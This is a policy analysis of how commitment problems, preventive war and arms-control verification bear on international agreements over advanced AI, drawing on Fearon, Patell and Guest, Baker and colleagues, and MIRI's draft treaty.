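In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model on 72 students. In each round, one student proposed how to divide a resource worth one dollar, and another accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost both students 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner received the whole resource in every remaining round. The responder had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% later, and both students knew this from the start. Each round had a 70% chance of leading to another for half of the students, and a 30% chance for the other half.

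In theory, responders should reject every first offer when another round is likely, because they will be weak in later rounds. When another round is unlikely, they should accept about 73 cents or more. The students moved in this direction once they had experience of the game. They rejected 63% of first offers when another round was likely and 51% when it was unlikely, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Among offers of at least 70 cents, where the theory predicts the largest difference, they rejected 61% and 35% respectively (p < 0.01).

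The experiment supports the claim that a longer future can make conflict more likely, but the students followed the theory only loosely. They accepted 39% of the generous offers that they should have refused, and refused 35% of those that they should mostly have accepted. In their first run through the game, the overall rejection rates hardly differed. Tingley also kept the power shift the same size throughout, so his results can't show how large or fast a shift must be to cause conflict.

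Preventive attacks are hard to study in real wars because they depend on what leaders expect, which is harder to measure than the power a state already has. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), built a statistical model of states' future power and used its forecasts to stand in for those expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This matches Fearon's argument, but a forecast that researchers make with hindsight may differ from what a worried government believed at the time.

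Fearon accepts that Germany's fear of Russia, the earlier example, made German leaders willing to risk a general war. But he doubts that fear of decline caused the First World War by itself, because those leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

Large shifts may also be less common than the theory's popularity suggests. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid power shifts caused by economic growth "exceedingly rare". Two states can change the balance of power much faster by signing an alliance treaty, but alliances rarely provoke preventive wars. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) argues that prospective allies avoid such wars by offering their common enemy concessions, and that these bargains are possible only if the allies limit how strong the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect. An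 AI agreement could similarly have a party with a new capability introduce it in stages on a published timetable.

### Bargaining over power itself

If a rising party can foresee that its strength will provoke an attack, it has good reason to give up some of that strength. Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) modeled it in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, two states negotiate over both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. If they can trade these resources freely, they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift would have been. A state that has handed over or scrapped part of its arsenal doesn't need anyone to trust its intentions, because it no longer has the means to demand more.

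In the running example, a rising party that expects its chance of winning to reach 70% next year could give up enough weapons, troops or computing power that its chance rises only to about 56%. The other side's chance would then fall only to 44%, so it would not need to fight now. The rising party would do better than if it provoked a war.

Chadefaux cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case of direct bargaining over power, since the Soviet missiles would have strengthened Moscow's position once they were ready for use. In another of his examples, the French prime minister pulled his country's troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but the two countries were still at war within days.

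Such a trade works only under several conditions. The peaceful result can break down if one state cares more about the future than the other, or if more than two states take part. Third parties and domestic politics can also make the trade not worthwhile. For AI, the hardest condition to meet may be that the resources given up have only military uses. In the basic model, a state that gives up a cannon loses only military strength. But the chips and data centres that might bring military advantage also run businesses and scientific research, so a government that gave them up would lose much of the wealth that the agreement was meant to protect. Restricting particular uses would sacrifice less, but a government could reverse the restrictions more easily than it could rebuild a scrapped data centre.

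### When a rival can arm in secret

Fearon and Powell take the power shift as given, but Debs and Monteiro point out in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that states often choose whether to build the weapons that would cause it. If everyone can see the decision, a state that started a large and rapid build-up would provoke an attack, so it doesn't start. In the running example, the state would get 4 from the war and 5 from keeping the even split. Peace then holds, even though the state still can't promise to behave moderately once it is strong.

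Secrecy changes this, because a state that might escape notice is tempted to arm and present its rivals with a completed shift in power. Its rivals know this and may attack without clear evidence that it is arming. Suppose that an even split is worth 5 to a party as long as its rival isn't arming. If the rival is arming secretly, the party gets 0.5 this year and has a 30% chance of winning a war next year, when it can demand only 2, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Attacking now is worth 4, so it is the better choice if the party believes there is more than a 37% chance that the rival is arming. The rival can't offer compensation for waiting either, since the offer would reveal the secret programme.

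At that level of suspicion, many attacks would hit states that were doing nothing wrong. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit such states. This may be because an effective threat deters most governments from arming, so fewer of the suspects are guilty. A state's denials do little to show that it is innocent. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that Iran calls its nuclear programme peaceful, as it would whether or not it wanted a bomb.

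AI falls between the open and secret cases. Companies announce their largest data centres, but outsiders can't easily tell what the models inside them can do. Governments also have non-military reasons to build AI, so they may find it harder to hold back from building AI than from building missiles.

### How fast AI could shift power

Rivals whose AI improves at the same rate keep the same relative ability. A shift in power depends on how much faster one side improves, and even a modest difference has large effects when both are improving quickly.

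As a crude assumption, let each side's chance of winning equal its share of the two sides' combined AI ability. The two start level, and one side's doubling time is always two-thirds of the other's:

| Leader's doubling time | Rival's doubling time | Rival's chance of winning after a year | Above the 43% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 24 months | 46% | Yes |
| 8 months | 12 months | 41% | No |
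| 4 months | 6 months | 33% | No |

The leader is 50% faster in every row, but only slow growth leaves the rival with enough power to keep the peace. Fast growth also makes small measurement errors more serious. If the leader doubles every 4 months, the rival's chance after a year is 44% if it doubles every 4.5 months and 40% if it doubles every 5. A two-week error in estimating the rival's doubling time could therefore change the judgment of whether the rival should wait or attack, and an intelligence agency is very unlikely to measure a foreign laboratory's progress that precisely.

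Power can shift even when both sides speed up equally. A side that is always six months behind has 41% of the combined ability if both sides' abilities double every year, but 33% if they double every six months. A side that has accepted a fixed lag may therefore find it intolerable once both speed up.

AI ability is a poor measure of power, so estimates of AI progress can overstate or understate how much power will shift. A country could become far better at AI and still be unable to stop a rival's nuclear missiles, or a small lead could be enough to find a decisive weakness in the other side's defences. The estimates are most useful for judging how much time negotiators have. Negotiators also need a separate military assessment of what each side could do in that time.

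### Would AI give one side a decisive advantage?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will develop overwhelmingly powerful AI first. A small early lead might grow into a much larger one. Some writers, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, claim that sole possession of such AI could upset nuclear deterrence and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

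Patell and Guest think it far from clear that the leader could gain a decisive advantage. It would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Against a nuclear power, even a very good defence might not be enough, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. They cite Coates, who concludes that these conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely.

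A state may attack a rival if it believes the rival will soon gain an advantage over it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A company's product can therefore change what a foreign government expects, even if the company's own government played no part in developing it.

Writers also disagree about how likely a preventive attack would be. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, as rating an attack highly likely, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems.

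The running example shows which assumptions matter in this disagreement. Suppose that a rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today. Next year, either the leader gains a decisive advantage and the rival gets nothing, or the odds stay as they are. The leader again offers everything it can this year. The rival's decision then depends on how costly a war would be:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage next year is above |
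|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 1 | It never attacks |

For a rival that expects a limited war, a fairly small chance that the leader will become dominant is enough to justify an attack. A rival that expects nuclear retaliation may find that no chance is large enough, which is a strong reason to doubt that preventive attacks are likely. But the threshold would be lower for a government that thought being crushed later was worse than losing a war now, and Patell and Guest accept that some governments might risk nuclear escalation to avoid being crushed. The table also assumes that a victory now would permanently prevent the leader's dominance. If the leader could rebuild its AI programme within a few years, an attack would be worth much less.

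A rival's doubts about AI can help keep the peace. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might be unsure of: whether AI can give a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each a 50% chance, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all three are true would be 12.5%, below even the lowest threshold in the table. At 60% each, the chance would be about 22%, and an attack would be worthwhile if the rival's expected losses from war were small enough. Modest reassurance on one of the three points could therefore prevent an attack without removing the rival's fear. A rival that expects to catch up later has even less reason to attack.

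### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of attack. If each power can sabotage the others' AI projects, none can expect to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour a balance of AI capabilities, which Patell and Guest describe as an alternative to promises of restraint. The idea resembles Forethought's suggestion that rivals stay vulnerable to each other. It also relies on Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, since a project that others can see and stop is hardly worth starting.

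Sabotage is worthwhile only if it provokes little retaliation and its effects last. In the example of the secret programme, a party that does nothing gets 2.3, and one that stops the programme for good gets 5, minus the damage it suffers from retaliation. If that damage is 0.5, half that of a war, sabotage is better than doing nothing if its chance of working is above about 19%. But if sabotage only delays the programme by a year, even certain success is worth just 0.27, which is less than the damage from retaliation. Damaged data centres can be replaced, so a power might have to attack repeatedly and risk a wider war each time.

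The threat also deters only powers that expect others to notice their project. A power that suspects a rival of hiding a dangerous project may attack a harmless one. An agreement that relies on the threat of sabotage would therefore need a shared definition of a dangerous project and some way for each party to show that its own projects do not meet it.

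## Checking whether a breach would be seen in time

Rivals that can see what each other's AI projects are doing have less reason to sabotage harmless ones. But this visibility helps against a breach only if the others can notice it, agree that it has happened, and respond within the breakout time. That is the time from when a party starts to cheat until it reaches a lead the others cannot undo.

Suppose the other parties need four months to notice a breach, one to agree and three to respond, eight in total. If the breakout time is 12 months, they have a margin of four months. If progress then doubles in speed, the breakout time falls to six months and the response comes two months too late, even though the inspectors are as good as before. To regain the original margin, the other parties would have to notice, agree and respond within two months.

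Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to notice a breach. Suppose instead that inspectors have a 10% chance each month of spotting it. Agreeing and responding still take four months, so with a breakout time of 12 months, they must spot the breach within the first eight. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With a breakout time of six months, they have only two months, and the chance falls to 19%.

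Whether these odds deter a breach depends on the stakes. Suppose a party gains 20 from a breach if the others don't catch it in time, and loses future cooperation worth 36 if they do. It does better to keep its word if the chance of being caught in time is above 20/56, or about 36%, so a 57% chance would deter it but a 19% chance would not. If the gain were 200 instead of 20, the chance would have to be above about 85%.

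Agreeing that a breach has happened can be hard because many alarms are false. Suppose that 5% of parties are cheating, and that the checks flag 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest parties. Only about a third of the alarms are then real. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a series of steps the inspecting side could take in ambiguous cases: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers, or impose partial penalties. Parties that settle the order and deadlines of these steps at signing won't have to negotiate them while one party is gaining from a breach.

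This test has an exception. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, a deal can be worthwhile even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slow side would see the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of arming in the meantime. But this assumes that the deal doesn't slow the response. A country that has closed its AI laboratories under a treaty will need longer to react than one that kept them running.

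### Inspection can reveal too much

Perfect monitoring is rare because inspectors learn more than whether a party is cheating. A visit to a military base, for example, may also show them how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, they argue, no deal is possible.

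In the earlier example of the disputed prize, inspections that raised one side's chance of winning from 50% to more than 60% would make fighting worth more to that side than an even split. The other side would have to refuse such inspections, even if no other kind could catch a cheat.

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. To be sure that the programmes were over, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could save time by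 treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach, but in Iraq this rule would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction over several years. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

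Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare. They calculate that the arms races they studied, including the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows that the conflict between openness and security arose in some very large arms races, but not that it caused the spending, and a few chosen cases can't establish how often it was the decisive obstacle. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal mainly because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

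### How states checked nuclear agreements

Most arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which by then made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably follow. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The two sides later agreed on narrower access. The United States also devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type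 without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the checks were good enough.

Data exchanges make both methods more useful. Each side declares what weapons it has and where they are, and the other looks for anything that doesn't match. An inspector who finds an undeclared missile doesn't have to prove what its owner meant to do with it. The two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. The International Atomic Energy Agency also checks declarations, mainly of civilian nuclear material. It can't punish breaches itself, so it refers apparent ones to governments.

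A party can also break its promise to cooperate with inspections. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Anyone judging an agreement should therefore ask how much each side could still see if the other stopped cooperating.

### A weapons programme under a treaty without inspections

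The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and also made ordinary medical products.

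In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The first strong sign of a breach thus came four years after the treaty took effect, and it took another 13 years for both sides to agree that there had been one. A formal complaint would have gone to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

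Inspections might not have been enough, because a vaccine plant needs much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. Despite inspections, Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider difficulty that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones. In this respect, AI is more like biology than missiles.

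### What there is to check in AI

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI into four tasks: confirming that a developer did the training it declared, that the resulting models meet the rules, that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If an agreement also limits research, inspectors have a fifth task, which is to check that those limits are followed.

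| What inspectors must check | Main methods | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Known systems are as declared and meet the rules | Confidential tests; repeating random parts of the training on trusted chips | Limited tests exist, but inspectors still lack reliable ways to detect faked results |
| Known chips do no undeclared work | Records signed by the chips; devices that read data passing between chips; power sensors | Limited versions of signed records exist; secure, complete systems do not |
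| There are no hidden data centres | Intelligence, satellite images and whistleblowers; tracking chips from the factory | Intelligence methods exist; full tracking is a proposal |
| Nobody is making forbidden algorithmic advances | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Governments could start soon, but with uncertain success |

The conflict between openness and security is severe for AI. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model itself, whereas learning how a missile works still leaves the work of building one. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal check would show one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

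Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, is meant to do this. The developer and the inspector each put encrypted data into a program that both have examined, and the chip runs the program without showing either party the other's data. An inspector could run a secret safety test on a secret model and learn only whether it passed, similar to how the sensor at the missile factory revealed only the type of missile. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

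Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. In 2024, testers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices attached to the chips would avoid some of these problems. A network tap would record a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors would check it for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Power sensors would show whether a data centre was using more electricity than its declared work needed. Both sides would have to trust the devices, so Baker and colleagues suggest shared, open designs and random inspections. Engineers still have to work out how to analyse the data reliably, and a small breach could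 fall within the sensors' margin of error.

Random sampling works well against large frauds. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider testing one device in every thousand. If a manufacturer has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 100 devices, it is less than 10%. Sampling at this rate may be good enough for an agreement about enormous training runs, which need many chips, but it would do little to stop theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may suffice.

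### The draft agreement against superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute believes that superintelligence built without far better safety methods could lead to human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

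The rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, known as training FLOP. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would require neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues doubt that current technology allows robust remote checks.

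The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. A low limit also gives more warning, because a cheating party breaks the rules well before it gains a decisive lead.

Rough arithmetic shows how large a group of hidden chips inspectors would have to find. Suppose that an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that training a model that would give its owner a decisive lead takes 10²⁶ operations. The second figure is a guess, for illustration only. Sixteen hidden chips would need about four years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A hidden group of 1,600 would reach it in two weeks but need four years to reach 10²⁶, so the others would have plenty of time to respond. With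 16,000 chips, costing about $500 million, reaching 10²⁶ would take less than five months. If noticing, agreeing and responding take eight months, inspectors need to be able to find any hidden group of more than about 9,500 chips.

A party might also cheat openly. If it had 100,000 chips in monitored data centres, it could expel the inspectors and complete the same run in just over three weeks. The others would notice at once, but a response that takes three months would be too late. A real attempt would also need preparation and experiments, which would give the others more time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place may make the breakout time too short. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the safe use of existing AI,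 and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement.

### Why better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations therefore allows more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it. After a little over four years at this rate, a developer could train a model as capable as today's banned ones with fewer than 10²² operations, and so would not need approval.

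The same trend shortens the breakout time. If the decisive model takes 10²⁶ operations at signing, the hidden chips needed to train it within eight months fall as follows:

| Years after signing | Operations needed | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 9,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 350 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120 |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to find groups of thousands of chips. In this example, those methods would be too coarse after about two years, or even sooner if chips improved.

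Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could use up a treaty's margin with little warning. AI systems that speed up research would have a similar effect.

The draft agreement therefore restricts both training and research on making training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think such research can be restricted because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check the permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, since these would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

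The restriction on algorithms is probably the weakest part of the draft. A new algorithm doesn't require a building, and its inventor can store it on a laptop. Baker and colleagues chose to monitor computing power partly because algorithms and data leave little physical trace. Inspectors might find a forbidden algorithm only when someone used it in a large training run, but the algorithm would make a large run less necessary.

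Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing power can hold indefinitely. They think verification should track the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before similar abilities become cheap. Governments that needed more time could slow this fall in cost by restricting chip production and expensive experiments. An agreement meant to give governments three years to prepare is thus much easier to check than one meant to last thirty.

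### Could verification be ready soon enough?

Optimists can point out that large AI projects are hard to hide. They are expensive and need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. Governments could start with intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower programmes while engineers build the technical systems. Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses ways to verify several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Harack's later essay, *AI Verification* (2026), argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

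Several imperfect methods can also combine into a good check. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of catching a breach in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But the methods may fail for the same reason. A government that can keep a small, loyal team quiet may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If all three methods always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40%.

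Baker and colleagues themselves think cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, which strongly supports the sceptics. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and few of the proposals have faced determined attackers. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, while the breakout time for AI may shrink each year. Even a perfect inspection system would not stop a party from cheating openly, or shorten the time the others need to respond.

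How soon verification could be ready depends on what inspectors must prove. Two governments could probably soon check that a company had run an agreed safety test on a model it declared. A promise not to train any model above a certain size, anywhere, would also require them to search for hidden data centres, and a worldwide ban on certain research would require governments to know what thousands of scientists are working on. There is much better evidence that governments could verify the first kind of agreement than the last. Negotiators who need the broader promises soon should assume that they will miss some breaches, and set the limits low enough that a small breach can't produce a decisive lead.

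## Giving the promiser something to lose

Catching a breach in time deters a party only if the party then loses more than it gained from the breach. Often all it can lose is future cooperation, which may be worth little to a party that has pulled ahead. A party that wants others to believe its promise can add to the loss by putting up a bond that it forfeits if it breaks the promise.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treated the ability to bind oneself as a kind of power. In one of his examples, being open to lawsuits helps a company borrow, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. In another, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She can make it safe for him to let her go by telling him about a crime of her own, which he could reveal if she reported him. Schelling also compared the nuclear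 balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, since each side leaves its population within reach of the other's weapons.

Firms protect their dealings in a similar way. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) links this protection to investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. A supplier that builds a plant beside its only customer is vulnerable to that customer. It is less vulnerable if the customer has installed machines that work only with the supplier's parts, because both would then lose if the relationship ended.

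A bond can also compensate the victim of a breach and show that the party posting it expects to keep its word, according to *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on such arrangements. But if a bond of 100 goes to the other party after a breach, that party can gain 100 by making a false accusation that people believe. Having a third party destroy the bond instead removes this incentive, but leaves a real victim with nothing. Destruction is probably safer for an AI agreement, where evidence of a breach will often be ambiguous.

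### Why a fixed bond stops working

Suppose a party would gain 50 by breaking its promise but would forfeit a bond of 100, so the bond deters it. If the gain grows by half each year, it reaches 75 after one year and 112.5 after two, so the bond stops being enough during the second year. Paying 10% annual interest on the bond helps only briefly, because after three years the bond is worth 133 and the gain is 169.

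The gap is far wider for the two powers who agree to split 10,000 units, because everything they own at signing is tiny compared with what the winner could keep. A useful bond would have to be a share of what the winner owns when it is tempted to break the deal. Honouring the deal leaves the winner with 5,000 units, so it would have to lose more than half of everything it then controls if it broke the deal.

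To keep up, the party could add to the deposit as the economy grows, a possibility Patell and Guest mention. But each new payment is another promise, and the party can break the agreement on the day a payment falls due. The existing deposit therefore has to cover the temptation until the next payment arrives. If the party pays annually and the temptation doubles every year, the deposit must start each year at twice the current temptation. If the temptation doubles every four months, the deposit must start at eight times. Monthly payments would reduce that to about 1.2 times, but a legislature is unlikely to approve a larger deposit every month.

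Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Their value wouldn't shrink relative to a much larger economy. But it is hard to know how much a government about to dominate its rivals would give up to get its national treasures back. A company could more easily deposit its own shares, which would rise in value with its success.

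### Signals that an aggressive state would copy

*Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest's paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, considers costly signals, which are actions whose cost may make a state's intentions believable. Patell and Guest divide these into four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it money or trouble? | Example |
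|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public pledge that voters and allies will remember |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some or all of it returned later | Yes | A deposit with a third party |

The troops and the base are standard examples of how a state shows that it is willing to fight. Showing restraint is harder, because an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from looking peaceful. Suppose a rival will attack now unless the United States reassures it, and that the United States would lose 10 in the war. Dominating the rival later is worth nothing to a restrained government and 50 to an aggressive one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 today to prevent the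 war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 60, since it would avoid the war and dominate the rival afterwards. The aggressive government can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faces.

Sunk and installment costs also don't change the later decision. Once either government has its advantage, it has already spent the money or will owe it whatever it does, so the aggressive one still takes the 50.

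With a penalty of more than 50 for dominating the rival, the aggressive government would still make the promise, but it would now do better to keep it. The rival never finds out which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either kind would keep the promise. The main positive result in Patell and Guest's formal appendices is that, with tied hands or reducible costs, peace can hold if the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain.

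The appendices also describe a case in which a signal does separate the two kinds of government. An aggressive government may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. If it fears this at least as much as a war today, and the penalty for domination is large enough (60 or more in the example), it will refuse to make the promise. The refusal reveals that it is aggressive, and in the model the rival then attacks. For preventing a war, a penalty that makes both kinds of government behave is therefore more useful than a test that tells them apart.

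### When power and intentions change

A penalty that deters cheating when an agreement is signed may fail to deter it later, for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the gain from cheating can outgrow the penalty, as it can outgrow a fixed bond. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions can change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it. No official has ever held the kind of power in question, so a rival has little evidence about how anyone would use it.

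In the appendix on changing intentions, a restrained government may turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. The rival stays peaceful only if the chance of this is no greater than its loss from a war now divided by its loss from being crushed later. If it would lose 4 from a war and 20 from being crushed, it stays peaceful when the chance is 20% or less. Suppose each election has a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government that stays in power. The chance is then 19% over two elections and 27% over three, so the promise reassures the rival if the advantage is expected within two elections, but not three.

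This calculation assumes that the penalty would not stop the new government from breaking the promise. A large enough penalty stops even aggressive governments, so negotiators should set it high enough to stop the most aggressive successor they consider plausible. The people they are negotiating with may be a poor guide to how aggressive a successor could be.

Domestic rules can make it harder for one leader to break a promise alone. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike (an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation). The wording of such a law matters. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover a quick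 attack by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Another gap concerns covert action. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about it, but in extraordinary circumstances can inform only eight senior members of Congress, and can extend that restriction after 180 days. Patell and Guest recommend closing such gaps, although they warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close. They think each of these measures would be too weak alone, but that several together might be enough.

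A government gives up almost nothing by offering diplomatic assurances, so they prove little by themselves. Regular talks can still help when intentions change, because a rival that hears from each new government doesn't have to rely on what an earlier one said.

### Putting computing power in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner meets agreed conditions. Escrow is the clearest example of a reducible cost, and in principle the parties can make the deposit as large as they need. One problem is deciding when to return the deposit. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and dominate its rivals afterward.

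Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to deposit something the owner can keep using. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. The deposit could last indefinitely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the deposit could last for a set period after American AI reached some level of ability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

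The share of a country's computing power that is abroad matters more than the number of chips it keeps there. Suppose a country keeps 60% of its computing power with the host and 40% at home. If the part at home doubles in a year and the part abroad stays the same, the foreign share falls to 43%, which is less than the half that the winner would have to risk in the example of the two powers. To maintain the share, the country would have to keep sending new chips abroad, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had declared all the chips it kept at home.

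A state strong enough to crush its rival may also be strong enough to take back its deposit. If it has a 60% chance of recovering a deposit of 100, its expected loss from a breach is only 40, which is too little to outweigh a gain of 50. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. That makes an attack harder, but a host within easy reach of the leading power offers little protection.

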